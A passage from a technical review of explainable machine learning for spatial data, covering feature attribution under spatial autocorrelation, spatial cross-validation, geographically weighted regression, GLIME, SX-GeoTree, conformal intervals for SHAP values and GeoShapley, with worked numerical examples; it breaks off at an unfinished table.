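So the answer depends on a causal diagram that the analyst has to supply. The values still describe the model's prediction, and they would help a geologist only if the diagram were right and the model had captured how moisture affects the slope.

### When an account of the model is enough

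This is not a problem for many purposes. Someone debugging a model needs to know what the model does, and an explanation that gave the true causes of landslides would hide the fault. In South Tyrol, the high rank of road distance was a useful warning because it accurately reflected a biased model. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for most uses of explainable AI because people usually want to understand the model itself.

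Steger and colleagues built a third model that deliberately included the bias from record-keeping. They called its output a landslide intervention index, a forecast of where the authorities will have to respond. The model had an AUC of 0.88 and a prediction rate of 0.95 for 64 landslides that caused damage in a storm in November 2019. A road service planning its maintenance can use distance to a road as a predictor without knowing whether roads cause landslides.

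An auditor who asks whether a model uses a forbidden variable needs the interventional values, but a model can also depend on that variable indirectly, through others that correlate with it. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index and found that the index still received credit in the observational values, because it correlates with features such as waist size. They regard this as a possible way to detect hidden bias, though an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such correlated variables. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both kinds of values for its auditing tool and compares them on US census data.

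Contesting a prediction may require an explanation of the model or of the place. If the owner of the house learns that closeness to the road added 0.25, but the road closed years ago, a faithful attribution is enough to demand a correction. The loan experiment also concerned the model, since it measured only how far applicants could lower their predicted risk. An owner who says that the slope is stable is making a claim about the ground and will need evidence from a geologist.

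## Spatial autocorrelation and the importance of variables

Distance to roads ranked first in South Tyrol because of the way officials recorded landslides. Even if the records were complete and accurate, the similarity between values at nearby places could distort importance scores.

### Variables that can replace one another

The portraits could predict soil carbon because together they indicated where a point was, and ordinary smooth variables such as rainfall can do the same. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested this on forests in central Africa. They trained a random forest to predict the coordinates of each square kilometre using only nine variables from satellite images and 27 on climate, terrain and soil. Its typical error was about 25 kilometres, in a study area spread over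 five countries. So a model can infer roughly where a place is without being given coordinates. If biomass differs between regions because of something nobody measured, an explanation of the model may attribute the difference to rainfall or infrared brightness.

Smooth variables can also stand in for one another. Suppose an analyst has two nearly identical temperature rasters from different providers, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the quantity to predict is their sum. A model that gives them weights of 1 and 1 predicts almost exactly the same values as one with weights of 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. Since each raster has an average of 0, its Shapley attribution is simply its weight times its value. Shuffling a raster with weight $\beta$ changes each prediction by $\beta(x'-x)$, where $x'$ is the value from another row. The average of $(x'-x)^2$ is twice the variance,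 so the mean squared error rises by $2\beta^2$. For a cell where both rasters have the value 2, this gives:

| Weights | Prediction | Attributions | Importance, shuffled separately | Importance, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 8 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 8 |
| 0 and 2 | 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 8 | 8 |

All these numbers are faithful to their models. But when the model splits the weight between the two rasters, each gets an importance of only 2, although temperature as a whole has an importance of 8. An unrelated variable with an importance of 3 would rank above both rasters in that model, but well below temperature in the other two.

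The table also makes permutation importance look better than it is, because a linear formula works equally well for any row. A random forest is trained only on rows in which the two rasters agree, and shuffling one of them produces rows in which they disagree. Like partial dependence, shuffling elevation or temperature also creates impossible places, such as a beach as cold as a mountain top. The forest's predictions there depend on accidents in how its trees split the data, so the rise in error partly measures the model's behaviour in places that cannot exist.

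### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) used gridded data to measure how correlation affects attribution methods in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. Building on an earlier synthetic climate benchmark, they started from monthly maps of sea surface temperature anomalies (departures from the usual temperature) on a coarse grid with 460 ocean cells. They estimated the correlation between every pair of cells and generated artificial maps with the same correlations. They gave each cell its own function, a line with several bends, and summed all 460 functions to get the output to predict. The correct attribution for a cell is therefore the value of its function.

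To strengthen the correlations, they repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ with a matrix $J$ that consists entirely of ones:

$$\Sigma_i=(1-w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1}+w_i\,J$$

The researchers made nine datasets by raising the weight $w_i$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. By this formula, two initially uncorrelated cells have a correlation of 0.1 in the first dataset, about 0.85 in the fifth and 0.94 in the sixth. Mixing in ones weakens negative correlations at first, so the researchers checked that the correlations became stronger overall.

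They did this with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million training maps and trained a set of ten networks for each combination, 360 networks in all. The networks in a set differed only in their random starting weights. They compared each network's attributions for 100 maps not used in training with the correct attributions and with those from the other networks in the set. They relied mainly on SHAP and on "input times gradient", which multiplies each cell's value by the gradient. They also tried LIME but left it out of the analysis because its attributions barely agreed with the correct ones.

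With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the correct attributions. The average even rose at first, and Krell and colleagues suspect this is because smoother maps are easier to learn from. But the agreement became much more variable, rising sharply in variability from the sixth dataset on. Some attribution maps were now very close to the correct answer, while others were further from it than almost any had been at weaker correlations. The ten networks also disagreed more with one another on some inputs. With a million training maps, the attributions were almost perfect however strong the correlation, but a century of monthly climate observations contains only 1,200 maps.

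The disagreement could mean that the networks had learned different functions or that the explanation methods had become less accurate. Krell and colleagues argue for the first explanation. In two faithfulness tests, which replace cells and check whether the output changes as the attributions imply, the scores hardly depended on correlation. They also found that adding up SHAP values over blocks of cells gave nearly the same result as applying SHAP to whole blocks. This was likely in any case, because the target is a sum of separate functions, so the two calculations must agree for any network that has learned it well. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, they found that the two calculations could differ greatly.

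Treating blocks of two by two cells as single units brought the attributions much closer to the correct ones. This suggests that the networks differed mostly in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Krell and colleagues recommend using such blocks, and also training several networks and comparing their attributions. In their experiment, the more similar the networks' attributions were, the closer they were to the correct ones, so differences can serve as a warning when the correct attributions are unknown. Similarity is weaker evidence that attributions are correct, since ten networks trained on South Tyrol's landslide records would probably all give distance to roads high importance. The experiment also used only one kind of network and a target without interactions between cells, and Krell and colleagues call for tests on other data and on convolutional networks.

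A single map doesn't show any of this. In *Geo-SMILE*, a paper on a new explanation method, Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) warn that unstable values can look like meaningful geographic variation when mapped.

### Near-copies in the test data

Permutation importance is a difference between two errors, so it depends on the data used to measure those errors. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. Analysts usually assign observations to folds at random.

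*Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications* (Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues, 2019) shows how random folds can inflate a model's score. The researchers mapped land cover around a research forest near Marburg in Germany. For training data, they outlined 364 patches of known land cover on an aerial image and used every one-metre pixel inside them, about 185,000 in total, or roughly 500 per patch. With random folds, almost every test pixel therefore had hundreds of training pixels from the same patch. The random forest's kappa, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map, was above 0.99 with random folds but 0.55 when the researchers held out whole blocks of the landscape.

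Ploton and colleagues found a larger drop for forest biomass, using data from more than 190,000 forest plots with 11.8 million trees. The model had an $R^2$ of 0.53 with random folds, so it appeared to account for about half the variation in biomass. $R^2$ was only 0.14 when the folds were 44 geographic clusters. The typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, slightly lower than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

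They then tested the model on one square at a time, after removing all training data within a given distance of it. $R^2$ was about 0.50 with no gap, 0.15 at 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100. They discarded test squares whose climate, terrain or satellite values fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions are unlikely to explain the drop. A model using only coordinates did about as well at every distance. Ranking the 36 variables by their importance in this model would therefore reveal little about what makes a forest heavy. The errors from the random test showed no spatial pattern, so a common check also missed the problem.

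Ploton and colleagues found something similar in a published global map of soil nematodes. The map's creators had reported an $R^2$ of 0.86 using 73 predictors, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 using only coordinates.

Random forests have this problem by default. Each tree leaves out some rows at random, and the standard importance score measures how much the error on these "out-of-bag" rows rises when a variable is shuffled. Because the rows are chosen at random, their neighbours are usually in the tree's training data. *Variable importance measure for spatial machine learning models* (2024), a paper on air pollution, proposes an alternative that needs no test error. At each location, the method sets a variable to a low value and then a high value from that variable's distribution, and compares the predictions. This still changes one variable while leaving the others fixed, so it can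 also create combinations of values that no real place could have.

### What happens to the ranking

In the Marburg model with all 16 variables, latitude, longitude and elevation were the most important, well ahead of the colours in the image. Meyer and colleagues then selected variables using a procedure that starts with the best pair and keeps adding the variable that most improves the cross-validation score, until no further variable improves it.

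With random folds, the procedure selected latitude, longitude, elevation and slope direction, and the resulting model's kappa was only 0.14 on held-out blocks. With spatial folds, it dropped the coordinates and elevation and kept steepness and some of the colour and texture variables. Kappa was then 0.56, hardly better than the 0.55 with all 16 variables, but the map changed a great deal. The full model's map had shown a straight border between beech forest and grassland that did not exist and a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground, and both errors disappeared. In a second test, on leaf density, the procedure again dropped coordinates and elevation, and $R^2$ on held-out clusters rose from 0.58 to 0.63.

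Meyer and colleagues point out that spatial validation alone does not change a fitted model. SHAP values for the full model could still rank latitude first, and that ranking would be correct for that model. The ranking changes when the analyst shuffles variables in distant test data or selects them by their performance on that data. If this selection drops elevation, it shows that what the model learned about elevation from these patches did not help it predict elsewhere, but altitude may still affect the trees.

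Dropping coordinates is not always right either. Li and Peng (2025), in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, generated data in which the effects of two variables differed from place to place. Models with plain coordinates were more accurate than models with Moran eigenvectors, a set of map patterns that range from broad to fine. Location mattered in these data, and the observations covered the whole map, unlike the clustered training data in Marburg, so the models had no large gaps to fill.

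### Objections to spatial cross-validation

Wadoux and others argued in 2021 that spatial cross-validation is the wrong way to measure a map's accuracy. If the observations are spread evenly over the area, every point on the map has an observation nearby, so holding out large blocks tests the model on harder predictions than the map requires. They prefer to collect test data at randomly chosen sites. Where that is impossible, they consider random cross-validation a possible substitute.

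In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated and extended the simulation behind this argument. They trained random forests on 28 variables to predict simulated biomass in part of the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value for every cell. Random cross-validation was reliable when the training sites were placed randomly, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Holding out blocks generally made the errors look too large, except when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic.

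They recommend choosing folds that match the intended use. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that does this by removing training points near each test point until the distances between test and training points resemble those between the unmapped places and their nearest observations. In the simulation, a version of this method gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region.

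This debate is about the accuracy of maps, and *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) notes that judging a model is a different task. Linnenbrink and colleagues do not study explanation, but they say that it probably requires tests that force the model to extrapolate. That seems right for anyone using importance scores to learn about forests, since a relationship that fails 50 kilometres away is unlikely to be causal. Someone who wants to know what the model relies on when it fills small gaps should measure importance at short distances.

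### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated variables as a group. In the example of the two rasters, temperature as a whole has an attribution of 4 and an importance of 8 in all three models. The drawback is that grouping hides which raster the model uses, and someone has to decide which variables belong together. Krell and colleagues point out that any cut-off for correlation is partly arbitrary, and that distant parts of the climate system can be correlated too. In *Interpreting Machine-Learning Models in Transformed Feature Space*, Brenning (2023) forms groups with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with a few weighted combinations of them, and tries this on a land-cover model with 46 features. The method works best when the variables in a group are linearly related and an expert can say what each combination means.

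Conditional Shapley values, the "observational" kind from the previous section, fill in missing variables with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose the model uses only the first raster, with a weight of 2, and the correlation between the rasters is $\rho$. If the relationship between them is linear, knowing only the second raster gives an expected prediction of $2\rho x_2$, so the attributions are

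$$\varphi_1=2x_1-\rho x_2,\qquad \varphi_2=\rho x_2$$

With both values at 2 and $\rho$ close to 1, each raster gets about 2. The other two models in the table give the same result, so the explanation no longer depends on which of the three models training produces. But a raster that the model never uses gets half the credit, as forest did in the earlier landslide example.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) worked on estimating such values. Krell and colleagues cite them for the finding that ordinary SHAP values can be far off even when the correlation is only 0.05. In the two-raster example, a correlation of 0.05 moves only 0.1 of the 4 points, so a large error presumably requires many variables whose small correlations add up. The analyst also has to estimate how all the variables vary together, which is difficult with 460 grid cells and a short record.

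An analyst can limit permutation to swaps between nearby places, so that a beach gets the temperature of another beach. But neighbouring values are so similar that the swap changes little. If they typically differ by a tenth as much as values from across the whole map, the squared error in a linear model rises by only a hundredth as much as it would if values were swapped across the whole map. The smoothest variables lose the most importance, so this method is biased against them, whereas unrestricted permutation is biased in their favour.

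Brenning's *Spatial machine-learning model diagnostics* (2023) instead measures importance at many distances. The procedure picks a test point, removes all training data within some radius, trains a model on the rest and records its error at the test point with and without shuffling a variable. After many repetitions with different radii, the average differences in error form a curve of importance against distance.

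Brenning tried this on 155 measurements of zinc in the soil of a Dutch floodplain. In a linear regression, elevation and distance to the river were about equally important at every distance. In a random forest, their importance rose steadily as the distance shortened, which Brenning attributes to the forest learning, and perhaps memorising, relationships that hold only near the training points. Brenning also tested a model designed to interpolate between neighbouring measurements at short range and gradually switch to a random forest by 500 metres. The curves showed this switch clearly, while ordinary importance scores did not.

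The floodplain study took 50,000 repetitions, and the method cannot control the distance if the model cannot be retrained. Wide gaps also leave less data for training, which is a problem for small datasets. At distances above a kilometre, an average of fewer than 100 of the 155 measurements remained. Shuffling can still produce impossible combinations of values, because the shuffled values come from the whole dataset. In a second study, of fruit crops in Chile, Brenning therefore grouped the correlated satellite variables before shuffling them.

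*Flexible nonlinear spatial autoregressive models under spatial confounding* (2026) offers a newer check that can be run before training a model. It breaks the map of each variable into patterns from broad to fine and does the same for the outcome in neighbouring places. If the two are strong in the same patterns, a model may fail to separate the variable's effect from that of the neighbours. The check only flags a risk, because a heavily smoothed model may make little use of those patterns. The paper therefore adds a second check for the fitted model.

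It is hard to say which remedy works best. *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning*, a review of the field, finds that a lack of systematic benchmarks makes spatial methods hard to compare. Anyone building a benchmark for importance scores would also have to decide whether correct scores are those true to the model or those true to the data.

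## What "local" means, and how to read a map of explanations

One remedy for correlated variables is to swap values only between nearby places. "Nearby" here means geographically close, but most explanation methods measure closeness by attributes, and a place has different neighbours under each measure.

A three-bedroom house in Seattle with 110 square metres of floor space is close in attribute space to a nearly identical house in Atlanta, about 3,500 kilometres away. Its geographic neighbours include a new studio flat on the same street, which has little in common with it. LIME's coefficients describe how the fitted model handles houses with similar attributes, wherever they are. Someone who wants to know what matters for prices on the Seattle street needs an explanation that includes the studio flat and excludes the Atlanta house.

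Adding coordinates to the inputs doesn't solve the problem. If the software standardises eight columns and sums the squared differences, latitude and longitude supply only two of the eight terms, so the house in Atlanta can still count as closer than the flat next door.

### Geographically weighted regression

GWR defines closeness by distance on the ground. At each location $i$ it fits a separate linear regression:

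$$y_i=\beta_{i0}+\sum_{k}\beta_{ik}\,x_{ik}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the observed outcome, such as a sale price, $x_{ik}$ is the value of variable $k$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. To estimate the coefficients, GWR weights every observation $j$ by its distance $d_{ij}$ from location $i$ and minimises

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\Bigl(y_j-\beta_{i0}-\sum_k\beta_{ik}\,x_{jk}\Bigr)^2,\qquad w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

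The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a bandwidth of 2 kilometres, sales 2, 4 and 6 kilometres away have weights of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. The studio flat counts almost fully and the house in Atlanta not at all. Analysts can also set the weights to zero beyond a certain distance, or vary the bandwidth so that it always includes the same number of observations.

GWR uses one bandwidth for all variables. Suppose the effect of floor area varies between districts, while the effect of distance to the coast is the same throughout the region. A narrow bandwidth captures the variation in the effect of floor area but makes the coast coefficients needlessly erratic, because each is based on few sales. A wide bandwidth steadies the coast coefficients but blurs the differences between districts. MGWR instead estimates a separate bandwidth for each variable. A bandwidth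 that spans the whole region indicates that the variable's effect hardly varies.

GWR and MGWR model the data directly, fitting their coefficients to actual sale prices, whereas LIME explains a more complex model by fitting coefficients to its predictions. GWR and MGWR also assume that relationships are straight lines within each neighbourhood, and *The Cartographer as Auditor* (Luo and Lou, 2026) points out that this may not hold. Suppose every house in a region gains $3,000 for each square metre up to 100 and $1,000 for each one beyond that. If all the houses in the centre are smaller than 100 square metres and all those in the suburbs are larger, GWR will estimate coefficients of about 3,000 in the centre and 1,000 in the suburbs. The map then shows a difference between places, although the relationship between size and price is the same everywhere.

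### GLIME

GLIME, short for "geographically localized interpretable model-agnostic explanation", replaces LIME's neighbourhood with a region on the map. Jin, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting households’ residential mobility trajectories with geographically localized interpretable model-agnostic explanation (GLIME)*, used US states as the regions. In LIME, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the case $x$. In GLIME it depends only on the region, so for a state $s$ it is in effect

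$$\pi_s(z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z \text{ is in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A household in El Paso therefore counts as much as one in Houston, more than 1,000 kilometres away, while a household just across the border in New Mexico doesn't count at all.

The researchers used records for 1,126,678 households from a commercial database covering 2012 to 2019. They trained a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, to predict what each household would do the following year: stay, move within its county, move to another county in the same state, or move to another state. The 75 input columns fell into five groups: previous moves, the neighbourhood, the state, the household's characteristics and the type of housing.

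Jin and colleagues altered one group of inputs at a time and measured the effect on the model's performance in each state. This is closer to permutation importance than to LIME, which uses the coefficients of a surrogate model. Previous moves were the most important group in every state. The neighbourhood and the state mattered more in North Carolina and Delaware than elsewhere, and household characteristics and housing type mattered more in Utah, North Dakota and Washington.

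Jin and colleagues suggest that people in North Carolina and Delaware are especially attuned to their neighbourhoods and to state policies. The model is too weak to support this. Its accuracy was 82.1 per cent, but always predicting "no move" would have scored 78.8 per cent, because households stayed put in that share of household-years. The model recognised only 11 per cent of moves within a county and 19 per cent of moves to another state. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these shares across all four outcomes, was 0.387, against 0.25 for guessing. These figures include the households used for training, so they probably overstate how well the model would predict moves by other households.

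The importance of the state variable is also hard to interpret. All households in a state have the same value at any one time, so shuffling it among them would change nothing. Any effect must come from giving them a value that no household in the state has.

GLIME's results depend on where the boundaries are drawn, as with any method that uses areal units. Jin and colleagues give the example of the New York metropolitan area, which extends into New Jersey and Connecticut. Someone who moves across the Hudson River may think of it as a move within the city, but it appears in the data as a move to another state. The boundary thus affects both the outcome and the region that the explanation covers. They suggest using metropolitan areas, or a division into urban, suburban and rural areas. Li adds that GLIME, like LIME, is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model in any particular region.

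### A separate model for each place

Another approach is to make the machine-learning model itself geographically local. *An ensemble framework for explainable geospatial machine learning models* (Liu, 2024) replaces GWR's linear regression at each location with a model such as boosted trees, trained on weighted nearby observations. It then applies SHAP, LIME or the trees' own importance scores to that model.

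Liu tested this on an artificial grid of 900 points with four variables whose true coefficients varied across the map. When the relationships were linear, GWR and MGWR recovered the coefficients well. In a second version, Liu squared the third variable and cubed the fourth. GWR and MGWR failed to recover the map of coefficients for the squared variable because its values were spread evenly around zero, so the outcome rose equally in both directions and the best straight line was nearly flat at every location. The importance scores of the local tree models did recover the pattern, because they measure how much a variable matters regardless of the direction of its effect.

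The framework applies the weights by multiplying both the inputs and the outcome by the square root of each observation's weight. In linear regression this is equivalent to minimising the weighted errors, but in other models it can distort the relationship between inputs and outcome. If $y=x^2$, an observation with $x=4$ has $y=16$. A weight of 1/4 halves both values to 2 and 8, although the true outcome for $x=2$ is 4. Weights of 0 and 1 avoid the problem, which may partly explain why smoothly declining weights without a cut-off performed worst in Liu's tests.

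Liu also compared 28 types of model within the framework. A random forest and bagging, a closely related method, predicted about equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 and 0.71. But the average correlation between estimated and true coefficients was 0.64 for the forest and 0.37 for bagging. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which coefficient map to believe.

Li describes a related method by Masrur and colleagues, a random forest that samples its training data by closeness in space and time. It predicted wildfires better than non-spatial random forests, and its local decision trees show how the importance of environmental variables differs between regions. However, these importance scores apply to groups of trees and do not explain individual predictions.

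### Reading a map of SHAP values

A GWR map shows coefficients, that is, how much the outcome changes when a variable increases by one unit. A map of SHAP values shows how far the variable moved each prediction away from the baseline. The two maps are easy to confuse because both show positive and negative numbers, often colored in the same red and blue.

Suppose a linear model predicts cases of heat-related illness per 100,000 people and has a coefficient of −2 for tree cover, so each additional percentage point of cover lowers the prediction by 2. Average tree cover is 50 per cent. A district with 40 per cent gets an attribution of

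$$\varphi=\beta(x-\mu)=-2\times(40-50)=+20$$

The prediction for this district is 20 cases higher because the district has too few trees. Someone who reads the map as a map of coefficients will wrongly conclude that trees make people ill there.

| District | Tree cover | Coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −2 | +20 |
| B | 50 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 60 | −2 | −20 |

The relationship is the same in all three districts, but the map would show one as positive, one as neutral and one as negative. Using a different reference mean could change these signs.

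For a linear model, a SHAP map is a map of the variable, shifted and rescaled. Shifting and rescaling don't change Moran's I, so the attributions have the same spatial autocorrelation as the variable. Tree cover, for example, usually forms large patches, so its attributions will too. A striking regional pattern on a SHAP map is therefore no evidence of spatial heterogeneity.

The analyst can plot the attributions against the variable's values to see the relationship. In the example, the three points lie on a line with a slope of −2. Dividing each attribution by the tree cover's distance from its mean also gives −2 here, but this method is fragile for complex models. At a tree cover of 50.1 per cent, which is 0.1 from the mean, an error of 1 in the attribution becomes an error of 10 in the slope.

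If the relationship varies across the map, an analyst can use GWR to regress the attributions on the variable's values, which gives a slope for each place. Li did this for the 2020 US election, using attributions from GeoShapley. The slopes for the share of Black residents, population density and the share of residents with a degree formed patterns similar to those of MGWR's coefficients. Some of the agreement may come from smoothing, since GWR produced the slopes and MGWR, a closely related method, produced the coefficients. Li calls such slopes exploratory, because they no longer have the properties that define Shapley values. In Liu's tests, the raw attributions were too noisy to recover the true coefficients without the GWR step.

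### Should neighbours have similar explanations?

Many researchers think explanations must be stable, meaning that a small change in the input should not produce a very different explanation. The requirement is usually that the distance between two explanations be at most a constant times the distance between their inputs. This again depends on what "close" means. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *SX-GeoTree* that spatial models should also take geography into account, and they built the requirement into a regression tree.

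The tree can split the data by a single variable or by location, using a slanting line or an ellipse on the map. An ordinary regression tree chooses the split that reduces the squared error most. SX-GeoTree multiplies this reduction by two other factors:

$$\text{gain}=(1-|I|)\times Q\times \Delta_{\text{error}}$$

$I$ is the Moran's I of the prediction errors, so the first factor favours splits that leave no geographic pattern in the errors. $Q$ measures whether similar places have similar explanations. To calculate it, the software makes one network that links places by the similarity of their inputs and another that links them by the similarity of their SHAP values. It multiplies the two sets of links together, so a pair has a strong link only if it is similar in both respects. $Q$ is the modularity of the combined network:

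$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between places $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of the links at $i$, and $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network. $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two places are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The full formula has another parameter that affects the size of the groups. Modularity is high when links within groups are stronger than expected by chance. If four places are linked only in two separate pairs, grouping them by pair gives a modularity of 0.5, and treating all four as one group gives 0.

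Because the factors are multiplied, the tree may choose a split that is less accurate but more consistent. If the errors have no geographic pattern, a split that reduces the error by 10 with a modularity of 0.10 scores 1.0, while one that reduces it by 6 with a modularity of 0.20 scores 1.2, so the tree chooses the second.

In a second version, two places count as similar if they have similar GWR coefficients rather than similar inputs. Kang and colleagues tested both on the economic output of 83 counties in Fujian, a province in south-eastern China, and on 21,613 house sales in and around Seattle. These are the results for the version that compares inputs:

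| | Ordinary tree | GeoTree (location splits only) | SX-GeoTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian: modularity | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Fujian: test $R^2$ | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Seattle: modularity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Seattle: test $R^2$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Modularity doubled in both places, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because SX-GeoTree, unlike the other trees, selects its splits partly to raise modularity. SHAP values also mostly varied less within each group of similar places than they did in the other trees, which is more independent support. In Fujian, SX-GeoTree was considerably less accurate than GeoTree, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.86. But with only 83 counties, all these accuracies are uncertain, and every tree scored higher on the test data than on its training data.

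A more basic objection is that real boundaries produce real jumps. Two identical houses on opposite sides of a street may differ greatly in price because they belong to different school districts. A model that has learned this should give the two houses different explanations, and penalising the difference would make the model worse. Kang and colleagues found something similar in Fujian, where the administrative centres had much higher economic figures than the counties around them and formed their own group, scattered across the map.

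The version based on GWR coefficients produced more compact regions, partly because neighbouring GWR regressions share most of their data and so have similar coefficients. Their smoothness is therefore weak evidence that the economy itself changes gradually.

It is also a mistake to take every jump for a real boundary. Decision trees predict in steps, so an attribution can change abruptly at 100 square metres only because the tree happened to split there. A jump is more credible if it follows a boundary known from other sources and reappears after retraining on different data.

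### Unstable attributions and intervals around them

An unstable attribution can still form a clear pattern on a map. In the earlier example of two nearly identical temperature rasters, one model gave the first raster a weight of 2, and an equally accurate model gave it a weight of 0. The first model's SHAP map of that raster shows a clear climatic pattern, with warm and cold regions, while the second model's map is blank. A reader who sees only the first map cannot tell that retraining could make the pattern disappear. Testing the map for spatial autocorrelation would not help, because the pattern comes from temperature itself.

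One way to find out is to retrain the model many times. For the election study, Li trained a model on each of 500 random resamples of the counties and recalculated the attributions. This gave a range of estimates for each county, and on the map of location effects Li greyed out the counties whose estimates were not clearly different from zero. The method takes a lot of computing. Resampling counties one by one also treats them as independent, but neighbouring counties resemble one another, so the ranges may be too narrow.

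GeoXCP puts intervals around attributions by a different method, conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on data held back from training. For example, an analyst who wants 90 per cent intervals for house prices might set aside 99 sales, predict their prices and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is $40,000, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus $40,000. On average, at least 90 per cent of these intervals contain the actual price if the new houses come from the same population as the 99.

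An interval of the same width everywhere is not much use on a map. *GeoConformal Prediction* (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2025) therefore gives more weight to errors from nearby places, so the interval widens where the model has done badly in the surrounding area. In a spatial regression test, its intervals contained 93.67 per cent of the actual values, compared with at most 81 per cent for intervals from resampling.

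In *GeoXCP*, Lou, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the method from predictions to SHAP values and tested it on simulated and real data. According to the software's PyPI page, the analyst supplies a fitted model, its training data, a separate calibration set with coordinates, a bandwidth and an acceptable error rate, such as 10 per cent. The software returns SHAP values with their uncertainty and a map of that uncertainty. Luo and Lou have also built an online map on which users click a place and choose a radius, such as 1 kilometre for house prices in Seattle or 80 kilometres for votes by county. The map displays the average size of each variable's SHAP values next to their uncertainty. Users can see which variables matter in an area and how far to trust the figures, but not whether the variables raise or lower the predictions.

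An interval around an attribution is harder to check than one around a price, because a sale eventually reveals the price, but nobody can observe the true contribution of tree cover to a prediction outside a simulation. The software's example also uses a single fitted model, so even if the interval is narrow, an equally accurate model could give a very different attribution, as with the two rasters. Retraining is therefore still a useful second check.

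Choosing a bandwidth again requires deciding what counts as near. Weighting errors by distance assumes that the model makes similar errors in neighbouring places, which is doubtful where a large house stands beside a studio flat. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes* (2026) proposes prediction intervals that take into account closeness in both location and attributes. For the house in Seattle, errors for similar houses in the same part of the city would then count more than errors for the flat next door or the house in Atlanta.

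## Location as a contributor to a prediction

A model that predicts house prices in Seattle uses each house's location and attributes such as floor area. An owner may want to know how much of the predicted price comes from the location. Standard SHAP software doesn't calculate this directly, because it gives latitude and longitude separate attributions.

### Why latitude and longitude belong together

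Suppose a predicted house price rises by $10,000 for each kilometre east and by $10,000 for each kilometre north. For a house 1 kilometre east and 1 kilometre north of the average location, each coordinate gets an attribution of $10,000. If the map grid is turned by 45 degrees so that one axis points north-east, the same house is 1.41 kilometres along that axis and at zero on the other. One coordinate then gets the full $20,000 and the other gets nothing, although the house and its predicted price have not changed. The split between the two coordinates therefore depends on the orientation of the grid, and only the sum of their attributions reflects the location itself.

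The way SHAP fills in missing values adds to the problem. To calculate latitude's contribution, the software keeps one coordinate of a house and takes the other from the reference data. If these data include houses in both Seattle and Atlanta, it will sometimes combine Atlanta's latitude with Seattle's longitude and use the model's predicted price for a point in the Pacific Ocean.

Treating latitude and longitude as separate players can also change the attributions of other variables, because Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the variables involved. Suppose a large garden adds extra value only in the north-east of a city, and the model needs both coordinates to identify the north-east. The garden's share of this interaction is a third if latitude and longitude are separate players, but half if location is a single player. If the model instead uses an embedding of eight numbers,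 needs all eight, and each is a separate player, the garden's share is a ninth. Li, citing work by Harris and colleagues on joint players, adds that treating the coordinates separately violates the theoretical properties of Shapley values.

### GeoShapley

GeoShapley makes all the location columns one player. When location is missing from a group, both coordinates come from the same reference row, so the software never mixes the latitude of one place with the longitude of another. It then splits each prediction into four parts:

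$$\hat{y}=\phi_0+\phi_{GEO}+\sum_{j}\phi_j+\sum_{j}\phi_{(GEO,j)}$$

The base $\phi_0$ is the average prediction over the reference data. The location effect $\phi_{GEO}$ is what the location adds by itself, and $\phi_j$ is what attribute $j$ adds regardless of location. The interaction $\phi_{(GEO,j)}$ is the further amount attribute $j$ adds because its effect at this location differs from its effect elsewhere.

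A small example shows how this works. A city has an eastern and a western half, and a model predicts house prices in tens of thousands of dollars:

$$f=10+4E+2X+3EX$$

$E$ is 1 if the house is in the east and 0 if it is in the west, and $X$ is 1 if the house has a garage and 0 if not. Half the houses are in the east, half have a garage, and having a garage is independent of location. A garage adds 2 to the prediction in the west and 5 in the east. The prediction for an eastern house with a garage is 19.

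The software needs the average prediction for each combination of known players. If only the location is known, the garage terms take their average values, which gives $10+4+1+1.5=16.5$. Li sets up a regression with one row for each combination and one column for each part:

| Known | Garage | Garage × location | Location | Constant | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
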